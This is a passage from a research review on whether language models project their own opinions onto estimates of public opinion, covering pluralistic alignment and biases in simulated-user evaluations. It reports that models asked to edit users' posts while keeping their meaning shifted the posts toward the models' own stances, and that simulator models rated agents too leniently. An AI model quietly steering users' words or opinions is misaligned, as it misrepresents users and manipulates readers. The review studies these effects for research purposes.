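### Changing one model's opinion

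Researchers can separate projection from a common cause by changing a model's opinion and checking whether its estimates shift in the same direction. In the second part of the proposed test, they train copies of one open model on different texts about the same questions.

| Copy | Training text |
|---|---|
| Yes | The model gives "yes" as its own opinion, with reasons |
| No | The model gives "no" as its own opinion, with reasons |
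| Other people | Other people give "yes" as their opinion, with the same reasons |
| Neutral | Descriptions of the topics without opinions |
| Survey | The actual percentages from surveys |

Only the survey copy's text should mention how common an opinion is. After training, researchers ask every copy for its opinion and its estimate, using new wording. With a projection weight of 0.25, the "yes" copy's estimates should be 25 points higher than the "no" copy's.

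The "other people" copy is necessary because any text that expresses an opinion is also evidence that someone holds it. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model's expectations of users changed even when documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text. If the "other people" copy's estimates rise as much as the "yes" copy's, exposure to the opinion is enough to explain the change.

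The copy trained on survey data tests whether a model's estimates of public opinion influence its own opinions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that training on survey results greatly improved models' predictions of survey responses, even for new topics and groups. If this training also moves the model's own opinions towards the majority's, its estimates may be influencing its opinions.

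Training can have side effects. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to prefer sports teams from particular regions also changed their political answers, but in no clear partisan direction. Researchers should therefore train each copy several times and include unrelated questions, to check that a model's estimates of how many people share its opinions change only on questions where its own opinions changed.

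Another option is steering, in which researchers change a model's activations directly, without new training text. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a small Qwen model to be more generous, which raised its average gift to another player from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. They also asked the model how generous it expected others to be. These predictions changed less when they steered the model's own generosity than when they steered its expectations directly. The model's own behaviour and its expectations of others seem to be partly separate, although this may not hold for opinions or in larger models.

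The five explanations predict different combinations of results.

| Explanation | Models that disagree on the same question | Copies trained to have different opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Models that favour a view give higher estimates of its support | Estimates follow the model's new opinion, and change more than after training on other people's opinions |
| Common cause | The same gap as for projection | Estimates stay the same, or change just as much after training on other people's opinions |
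| Pull towards 50% | No gap, but all models overestimate unpopular views and underestimate popular ones | Estimates stay the same |
| Stereotypes | No gap, but errors change with the group and exaggerate group differences | Estimates stay the same |
| Favourable descriptions | No gap, but all models overestimate answers that make people look good, and do so less without post-training | Estimates stay the same |

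If the first part gives a weight of 0.25 but changing a model's opinion moves its estimates by only 5 points, projection probably accounts for about a fifth of the gap between models. Unchanged estimates are evidence against projection only if the training changed the model's opinion. If a copy says "yes" to the exact question from its training but "no" to a rewording, it hasn't learned a stable opinion that it could project.

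## What would projection do to models meant to represent many views?

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve or represent people with differing values. Projection could undermine this aim, because a model that overestimates support for its own opinion must underestimate support for the alternatives. No one appears to have published a projection weight for a current model, so we can only calculate how much harm a given weight would do. The evidence that models' opinions affect what people write and read is more direct.

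### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can be pluralistic. The first is Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

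A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests, such as a religion, a political philosophy or a national culture, so a novelist may prefer it. A researcher piloting a survey may prefer a distributionally pluralistic model, which gives each answer as often as people in a particular population would.

A question about guns shows how projection could affect each of them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights, and found six distinct views. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights, and the remaining 34% held four other views. Only about 60 people answered each question, so the 5% is about three people.

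Suppose a model favours stricter laws and has a projection weight of 0.25. It multiplies the actual share of every view by 0.75, then adds 25 points to the result for its own view. Its estimates are 0.75 × 61% + 25% = 70.75% for stricter laws and 0.75 × 5% = 3.75% for the mixed position.

**Presenting the range.** Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of support as one way to decide which answers are reasonable. If a developer told the model to include every view with at least 4% support, it would leave out the mixed position and any other view with an actual share between 4% and 5.3%. They also suggest stating how much support each answer has, so that a fringe view doesn't look as popular as a mainstream one. But a projecting model would tell readers that 71% of people want stricter laws.

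**Adopting a perspective.** Suppose the user asks for the views of gun owners, 20% of whom want stricter laws. The model would express support for stricter laws 0.75 × 20% + 25% = 40% of the time, twice as often as it should. Stereotyping would have the opposite effect, and it seems to be the larger problem for simulated Republicans.

If a model meant to match public opinion projected its own support for stricter laws, it would argue for them in about 71 of 100 conversations instead of 61, and every other view would appear a quarter less often than it should. The distortion is larger if the model holds an unpopular view. If it favoured the mixed position, it would express that view 29% of the time, and support for stricter laws would fall from 61% to 46%, which is no longer a majority.

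These harms occur only if the model relies on its own estimate of what people think. If the developer takes the list of views from a survey, projection can't remove one from the list.

### Training a model to favour one side

The best experimental evidence concerns the second form. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy for each side of six disagreements, which made 12 copies of each model. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side.

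The researchers then tested the copies on new questions in three ways. They asked for an answer without naming a perspective, told the copy to follow one side's principle, and asked which of the two options expressed that principle.

The copies soon chose the side they had been trained on in nearly every new question. With more training, they also became worse at following the other side's principle when told to. When they failed, they gave their trained side's answer regardless of which principle the prompt named. In most of these cases they also failed to identify which option expressed the principle, so they were usually not refusing to follow instructions.

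This experiment resembles the second part of the test proposed in the previous section, because the researchers changed a model's opinion and then checked what the model attributed to a different perspective, but they didn't ask how many people hold each view. The copies may also have learned to pick a certain kind of option regardless of the question. Some copies that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability declined too as training continued.

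Dierking and colleagues largely reversed the damage by training the Llama copies to recognise which option expressed each principle. The copies' ability to follow either side rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while their default opinions mostly stayed the same. A model can therefore favour one view and still represent another.

### When models edit people's posts

A model's opinion can also affect what it writes even when nobody has asked for that opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models Twitter posts with requests such as "Improve the following post", and told them to keep the user's voice and meaning. In a second task, the models turned arguments from websites into posts. The two tasks covered 13 topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy.

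Five text classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers compared the scores before and after editing. Their main analysis included only posts that stayed on the same side, because users would probably not publish a post that contradicted their own view. Even among these posts, the edits shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B moved Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of the six topics, all except atheism.

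The excluded cases show how much an edit can change a text. The table gives the percentage of texts that changed sides for two of the models. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from the second task.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
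| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

To test whether these shifts matched the models' own opinions, the researchers asked five of the models to write a statement about each Twitter topic, beginning with "I believe that". The opinions in these statements correlated with the shifts at 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. The correlation is based on 30 combinations of model and topic, but because the models resembled one another, the evidence is closer to six independent observations than to 30.

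Atheism doesn't fit the pattern, because the models wrote favourably about it but moved posts against it. For a few other combinations, the shift was not statistically significant.

Some of the shifts may not come from the models' opinions. One user mocked alarm about melting ice and called climate change a hoax, and Ministral 3 8B turned the joke into a sincere warning, perhaps because it missed the sarcasm. A request to make a post more engaging may also encourage a positive tone. But a positive tone can't explain the shifts on the death penalty, since both models in the table mostly moved texts toward opposing it.

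Tsirtsis and colleagues also gave Gemma a range of political viewpoints in its instructions. As these became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion in its edits weakened and then reversed. An opinion in the prompt can therefore change how a model edits, much as an inserted answer changed the estimates in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. But Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't ask the model how many people hold each view, so their result isn't evidence of projection.

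A model's lean can also come from the company that deploys it. One study used 78 posts about abortion to test the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post. Grok's claims supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers removed a single instruction, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

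### From one post to public opinion

To study what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard theory of how opinions spread. Each person's next opinion is a mixture of their original opinion and the opinions in the posts they read:

next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts.

The number λ measures how stubborn the person is. The researchers added an AI system that edits every post before others read it. In the simplest version,

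opinion in the post = *m* × writer's opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν,

where ν is the position towards which the AI pulls every post. This has the same form as the projection formula, with a weight of 1 − *m* on the AI's position. The difference is that the AI changes what people appear to think, instead of misjudging it.

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion is the initial shift multiplied by

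(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)].

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, the AI pulls posts towards 1 with a weight of 0.25, and people's stubbornness, λ, is 0.3. The first round of edits raises the average opinion in posts by 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. The multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 1.47, so people's average opinion eventually rises by 0.22, to 0.62. The multiplier is larger when people are less stubborn, because they keep responding to edited posts from others who have already shifted.

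The researchers then simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using the shifts they had measured for Gemma. When the AI edited the posts of 60% of users, the long-run change in average opinion about abortion was up to 8.9 times the initial shift. The effect was strongest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

These simulations involved no people. They assume that users in the 60% accept every edit and that readers respond to an edited post as they would to the writer's own words. Nobody has measured such an effect on a real platform. LinkedIn offered a similar editing feature for more than two years but has since withdrawn it.

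### How much of the range do models cover?

The gun question comes from OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues built to measure the first form of pluralism. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well the responses of eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used these votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A response covers a view if the group that holds that view gives the response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

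*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models each covered between 35% and 42% of the views on average, after adjustment for differences between questions. DeepSeek V3 covered the most. The eight models' responses combined covered only 69%. The paper also found that models cover fewer views once the user reveals a belief.

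Low coverage is not necessarily a sign of projection. On the gun question, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six views, while the other seven models covered none, not even the majority's. A model that projected its own opinion should at least have represented the people who shared it. Across all 60 questions, larger groups felt only slightly better represented than smaller ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't ask the models for their own opinions or for estimates of each view's support. Those answers would show whether models leave out the views whose support they underestimate.

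### Could the same bias enter the measurement?

Because human ratings are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version of OvertonBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts how a participant would rate a new response, using the participant's written view and some of their ratings of other responses. If Gemini projects its opinions onto participants, it may overestimate how well they feel represented by a response that matches those opinions.

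The table compares the coverage scores on the 15 political questions.

| Model | Human ratings | Gemini's predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

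The researchers report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated results. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven kept theirs in every comparison. If we rank all eight models by the predicted scores in the table, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moves from seventh place to first. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

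This doesn't show that Gemini projects its opinions. It gave the lowest score of all to Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model from its own developer, but that score, like those of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, is based entirely on predicted ratings. Comparing Gemini's errors for people who agree with it and people who don't would help test for projection. The answer matters because the researchers suggest that developers use the automated scores to choose between versions of a model, which could favour versions that Gemini wrongly predicts people will like.

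### Giving people a real choice

Developers often train models on people's choices between several responses. If all the responses express similar values, developers can't learn from those choices that people would have preferred something else. For example, a grieving user might want a reply that draws on their faith, but every response they can choose from might be secular.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses that expressed different values, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English responses almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. These responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

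Asking the same model for four separate responses produced little diversity in values. On average, only 15% of these sets of four included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security and survival. When the researchers instead asked for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

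The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. People made all the choices in the dataset, but in the experiments that tested the sampling method, GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and judged the trained models. Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against hand-labelled examples, and it was right 78% to 86% of the time.

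A model trained on choices between similar responses might learn that nearly everyone prefers its own values. Community Alignment could reduce this possible source of error in the model's estimates of public opinion, though it doesn't correct those estimates directly.

### Training towards a target and using real surveys

Training can also control how often a model expresses each view. Ordinary training rewards the preferred response, so even a small difference in reward can eventually make a model give one view almost every time. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty when the mix of views in the model's responses differs from a target chosen by the developer. In theory, for two or more views, the result is

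share of a view ∝ (share after ordinary training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α,

where the symbol ∝ means that the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%, and α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it). Suppose ordinary training would make a model argue for stricter gun laws 95% of the time, and the target is 61%. With α = 0.5, the model would do so about 84% of the time. In two small tests with a Llama 3 model, the method moved the mix of views closer to its target while the model still learned a separate preference.

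If the developer sets the target by asking a projecting model what the public thinks, the target becomes 71% instead of 61%, and training builds that error into the new model. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) avoids this by using survey data on people's values for every question. By contrast, *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) lists some methods that use no survey results, such as naming a country in the prompt or averaging the answers of models trained on different communities' texts.

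Surveys don't cover every question, but a small survey may be enough if a model predicts the missing answers. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from volunteers who compared policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. He trained older models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to predict the volunteers' other choices. A random sample combined with these predictions gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. Researchers can test such predictions for projection by hiding some real answers from the model.

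When no survey is available, the best option is probably to ask the model for percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most accurate percentages in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026). A model should still label each percentage as a survey result or its own estimate, so that readers know which figures projection could have affected.

### Should a model match the public at all?

Matching public opinion is often the wrong goal. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a customer service chatbot shouldn't vary its answers at random. It is also unclear which population a chatbot with users around the world should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when people largely agree, a model that nearly always gives the same answer may represent them well.

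Even a real loss of variety between answers may be harmless. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training usually moved models' answer probabilities further from survey results. But *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of diversity in open-ended answers to better quality control and to longer answers that combine several views. A model that changed in this way would be worse at distributional pluralism but better at Overton pluralism.

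A model can hold an unpopular opinion without projecting it onto others. It could favour the mixed position on guns and correctly report that about 5% of people share it, which would give it a projection weight of zero. Training it to adopt the majority's view or to withhold its opinions would not make that estimate more accurate. Training it to withhold its opinions could also leave a bias in its estimates while hiding the stated opinion that researchers need to detect the bias.

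## What would projection do to tests that use simulated users?

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users, language models that play the human side of a conversation. Simulated users cost less than real ones and are always available, but the test is useful only if they react as people would. A simulator that projected its own preferences onto users would make the answers it prefers look more popular than they are. Researchers have found large differences between simulated and real users, but no one appears to have tested whether the simulator's own preferences cause any of them.

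### How a test with simulated customers works

A widely used example is τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, the model under test, called the agent, serves a customer by looking up and changing records in a database while following the company's policies. Another model plays the customer.

In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The simulator receives these instructions, but the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. At the end, a program marks the task as a success only if the database exactly matches the correct result and the agent's replies included any information the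 customer had asked for.

The simulator's opinions can have little effect on this score, because the instructions specify what the customer wants and nobody asks whether the customer is satisfied. The way the customer talks can still affect it, since an agent may order the wrong keyboard if the customer forgets to mention the backlight.

### Real customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much an agent's score depends on the model that plays the customer. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports a wider range for a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average score varied from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user. If two developers test their agents with different simulators, one agent could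 easily appear better only because of its simulator.

The researchers then replaced the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each person completed 4 of 18 retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks that failed in every run to tasks that succeeded in every run.

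They measured how well simulated customers predict results with real ones using a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human attempts at that level × |success with people − success with simulated customers|).

An error of 0 would mean the agent did equally well with real and simulated customers at every level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks that always failed with simulated customers, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of real customers. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of real customers. These errors partly cancel out in the overall success rates, which were 45.2% with Americans and 50% with simulated customers.

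The table compares participants aged 18 to 34. The American groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate the effects of dialect and race.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
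| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Simulated customers predicted results least accurately for Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and with 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, with a calibration error of 20.3 points.

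Some of the calibration error would probably occur even with perfectly realistic simulators, because five runs measure a task's difficulty only roughly. A task with a 20% success rate has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), and it would then count as impossible. This imprecision can't easily explain the differences between groups, since everyone's tasks came from the same set of 18.

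Changing the simulator's prompt reduced calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

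### Simulated customers are too cooperative

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 Americans to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one.

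Real customers wrote shorter and blunter messages than simulated ones. In a task about returning an air purifier, a person answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. The table shows how often each kind of message occurred across the tasks.

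| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators make the agent's job easier by giving all the details at once and tolerating its mistakes. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still reveal much more of the task in their first message than real users, who reveal 56% of it. But early disclosure may not be why agents score higher with simulators. In *UserProxyBench*, agents scored 4 points lower when the simulated user revealed information too soon.

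The ratings are more relevant to projection, because they can reflect the simulator's own preferences. After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey about the agent, and the researchers had models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's range for how human-like it was and by 18% for the overall rating. However, it was slightly less likely than people to mark the task as completed.

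GPT-5.1 and the agent both come from OpenAI, so GPT-5.1 may have rated the agent higher because their styles are similar. Other models' ratings followed a similar pattern, which makes general leniency more likely, although the models could all be biased toward that style.

### Simulators based on real conversations

One remedy is to copy the habits of real users. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, took conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs, and had GPT-4o describe how each user writes. This produced 7,275 profiles made up of instructions such as "Avoid using terminal punctuation in one-line responses", with examples from the user's messages. They then recreated 600 conversations with and without a profile. A judge compared each simulated user with the real one on five aspects, including tone and pacing, and found a match 45.3% of the time with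 profiles and 24.2% without.

On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, though the effect for individual simulators ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. Zhu and colleagues had no real people complete these tasks, so it's unclear whether the lower scores are more accurate. The profiles also describe how people write, not what they think, so they could make a simulator drop capitals and punctuation without changing which answers it approves.

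*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test at Google of whether simulated users get annoyed when they should. The team collected more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with a chatbot. Some shoppers got a helpful agent, and others unknowingly got one designed to be confusing. The shoppers also reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

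The team built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One received only general instructions, one also saw similar human conversations as examples, and one was trained on human conversations. In the main test, the two simulators that used human data saw only conversations with the helpful agent, then talked to the confusing one. Both showed more frustration, as people had, while the simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient. A classifier could still distinguish nearly all the simulated conversations from human ones.

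The test compares good service with bad, and nearly everyone prefers good service. Projection would be easier to detect on questions where people disagree, such as whether an answer about a car ban is fair.

### Do simulated users share the simulator's preferences?

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which real and simulated people judged the same four chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to all four without knowing which was which, then rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile of the person's demographics, values and preferences for how AI should behave. In one version it ranked the chatbots based on the person's actual conversations, and in another it had its own conversations with them first.

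The simulated rankings were accurate overall, but when GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it swapped the top two chatbots, which people had ranked close together. GPT-4o was much less accurate about individuals. It identified a person's favourite 40.1% of the time from the real conversations and 32.3% from its own simulated ones, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

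Many of these errors had nothing to do with opinions. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time. The choice of topics looks more like projection, although a habit of avoiding certain topics isn't an opinion about them. When asked to discuss something controversial or important to them, simulated users favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, and only real people raised abortion or the war between Israel and the Palestinians. Kirk and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4o's training and safety rules.

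The experiment does not include a ranking of the conversations by GPT-4o without a profile, which would show its own favourites. If its wrong guesses about people's favourites tended to match these, that would be evidence of projection.

Simulated users may also approve of too much because the model reverts to acting as an assistant. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) discusses research showing that simulators tend to behave like helpful assistants even when they play someone else. Models' tendency to see people as rational and well-meaning could have a similar effect. For answers the model itself dislikes, an agreeable simulator would still overestimate approval, while a projecting simulator would underestimate it.

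### How a worse answer can win

Suppose a developer is choosing between two answers to a question about car bans and asks simulated users whether they approve of each. Among real users, 40% would approve of answer A and 50% of answer B. The simulator itself approves of A but not B, and has a projection weight of 0.25.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real users who approve | 40% | 50% |
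| Simulator's own verdict | Approves | Disapproves |
| Simulated users who approve | 0.75 × 40% + 25% = 55% | 0.75 × 50% = 37.5% |

In the simulated test, answer A wins by 17.5 points, although real users prefer B by 10. More simulated users wouldn't correct this. With 1,000 for each answer, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4 points, so the developer would be confident in the wrong result.

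In general, if *a* and *b* are the actual approval rates, A's lead among simulated users is

(1 − *w*)(*a* − *b*) + *w*.

With a weight of 0.25, A wins unless B is more than 33 points more popular. Even with a weight of 0.1, A can win when B is up to 11 points more popular. Projection changes the order only when the simulator prefers one answer to the other. If it approved of both, it would put them at 55% and 62.5%, and B would correctly win.

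The effect is usually smaller for whole chatbots because they give many different answers. If the simulator approves of 80% of one chatbot's answers and 60% of another's, a weight of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 20 = 5 points to the first chatbot's lead, which could still decide a close comparison.

Other biases can also change how chatbots rank. If simulated users volunteer every detail, a chatbot that asks good questions loses its advantage over one that asks none.

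### Why agreement between models is weak reassurance

Using the same model for several roles can hide the error. Suppose one model writes an answer, plays the users who approve of it, and then judges their reactions plausible. These look like three successes, but all of them may come from the same preference. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the profiles, play the users, play the agent and judge the match in their 600 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates varied least between runs when GPT-4o played both agent and user. They suggest that results may be more stable when the two models are similar, though stable results can still be wrong.

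Using models from different companies helps only if their preferences differ. Aldahoul and colleagues surveyed 43 models, and all of them leaned towards the Democrats. Suppose five simulators all approve of answer A and disapprove of answer B, with projection weights between 0.2 and 0.3. They would estimate approval at 52 to 58% for A and 35 to 40% for B, so all five would choose A even though B is more popular.

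*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much error different models share. Six models from four families answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors. Comparing the models with one another can't reveal this shared error, because it moves all their estimates by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

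About 65% of the shared error was also the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared countries. A developer who compares two answers can't count on the error cancelling out, because projection raises the score of whichever answer the simulator prefers and lowers the other's. The models simulated survey respondents rather than chatbot users, and their shared error could come from stereotypes or similar training data instead of projection.

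### Checks an evaluator can run

An easy first step is to have the simulator judge every answer without a persona, in a separate conversation. If it approves of A and not of B, real users prefer B whenever the projection weight is greater than A's lead among simulated users, which is 0.175 in the example. If it gives both answers the same verdict, projection can't have changed which one won.

Evaluators can also repeat the test with simulators that prefer different answers. If each simulator's users share its preference, the ranking depends on which model plays the user, and the evaluator shouldn't trust it. To find out whether agents benefit from being tested by a related model, evaluators can pair every agent with simulators from several companies and use a judge from a different company. They should also vary the order of the answers, because order strongly affected GPT-4o's rankings.

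To separate preference from quality, the test should include good answers that oppose the simulator's opinion and poor answers that support it. For the car ban, these might be a well-reasoned case against the ban and a careless one in favour. Some of the simulated users should disagree with the simulator, and their opinions should be based on those that real users gave before seeing any answers.

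Evaluators can test their measures of realism by deliberately biasing a simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes one such bias, "agent favoritism", in which researchers tell the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. If the measures don't detect this bias, they are unlikely to detect projection.

None of these checks can replace real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Comparing even two answers with real users can take many people. If 50% approve of answer B and 40% approve of answer A, a test needs nearly 400 people per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming different people judge each answer.

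Measuring projection across many answers requires fewer people per answer. An evaluator could collect 20 human verdicts on each of 100 answers, subtract the human approval rate from the simulated one, and test whether the differences are higher for answers the simulator itself approves of. The test should control for each answer's popularity, so that a tendency to predict rates too close to 50% isn't mistaken for projection. If several simulators disagree, the evaluator can estimate the projection weight with the equation used for survey questions.
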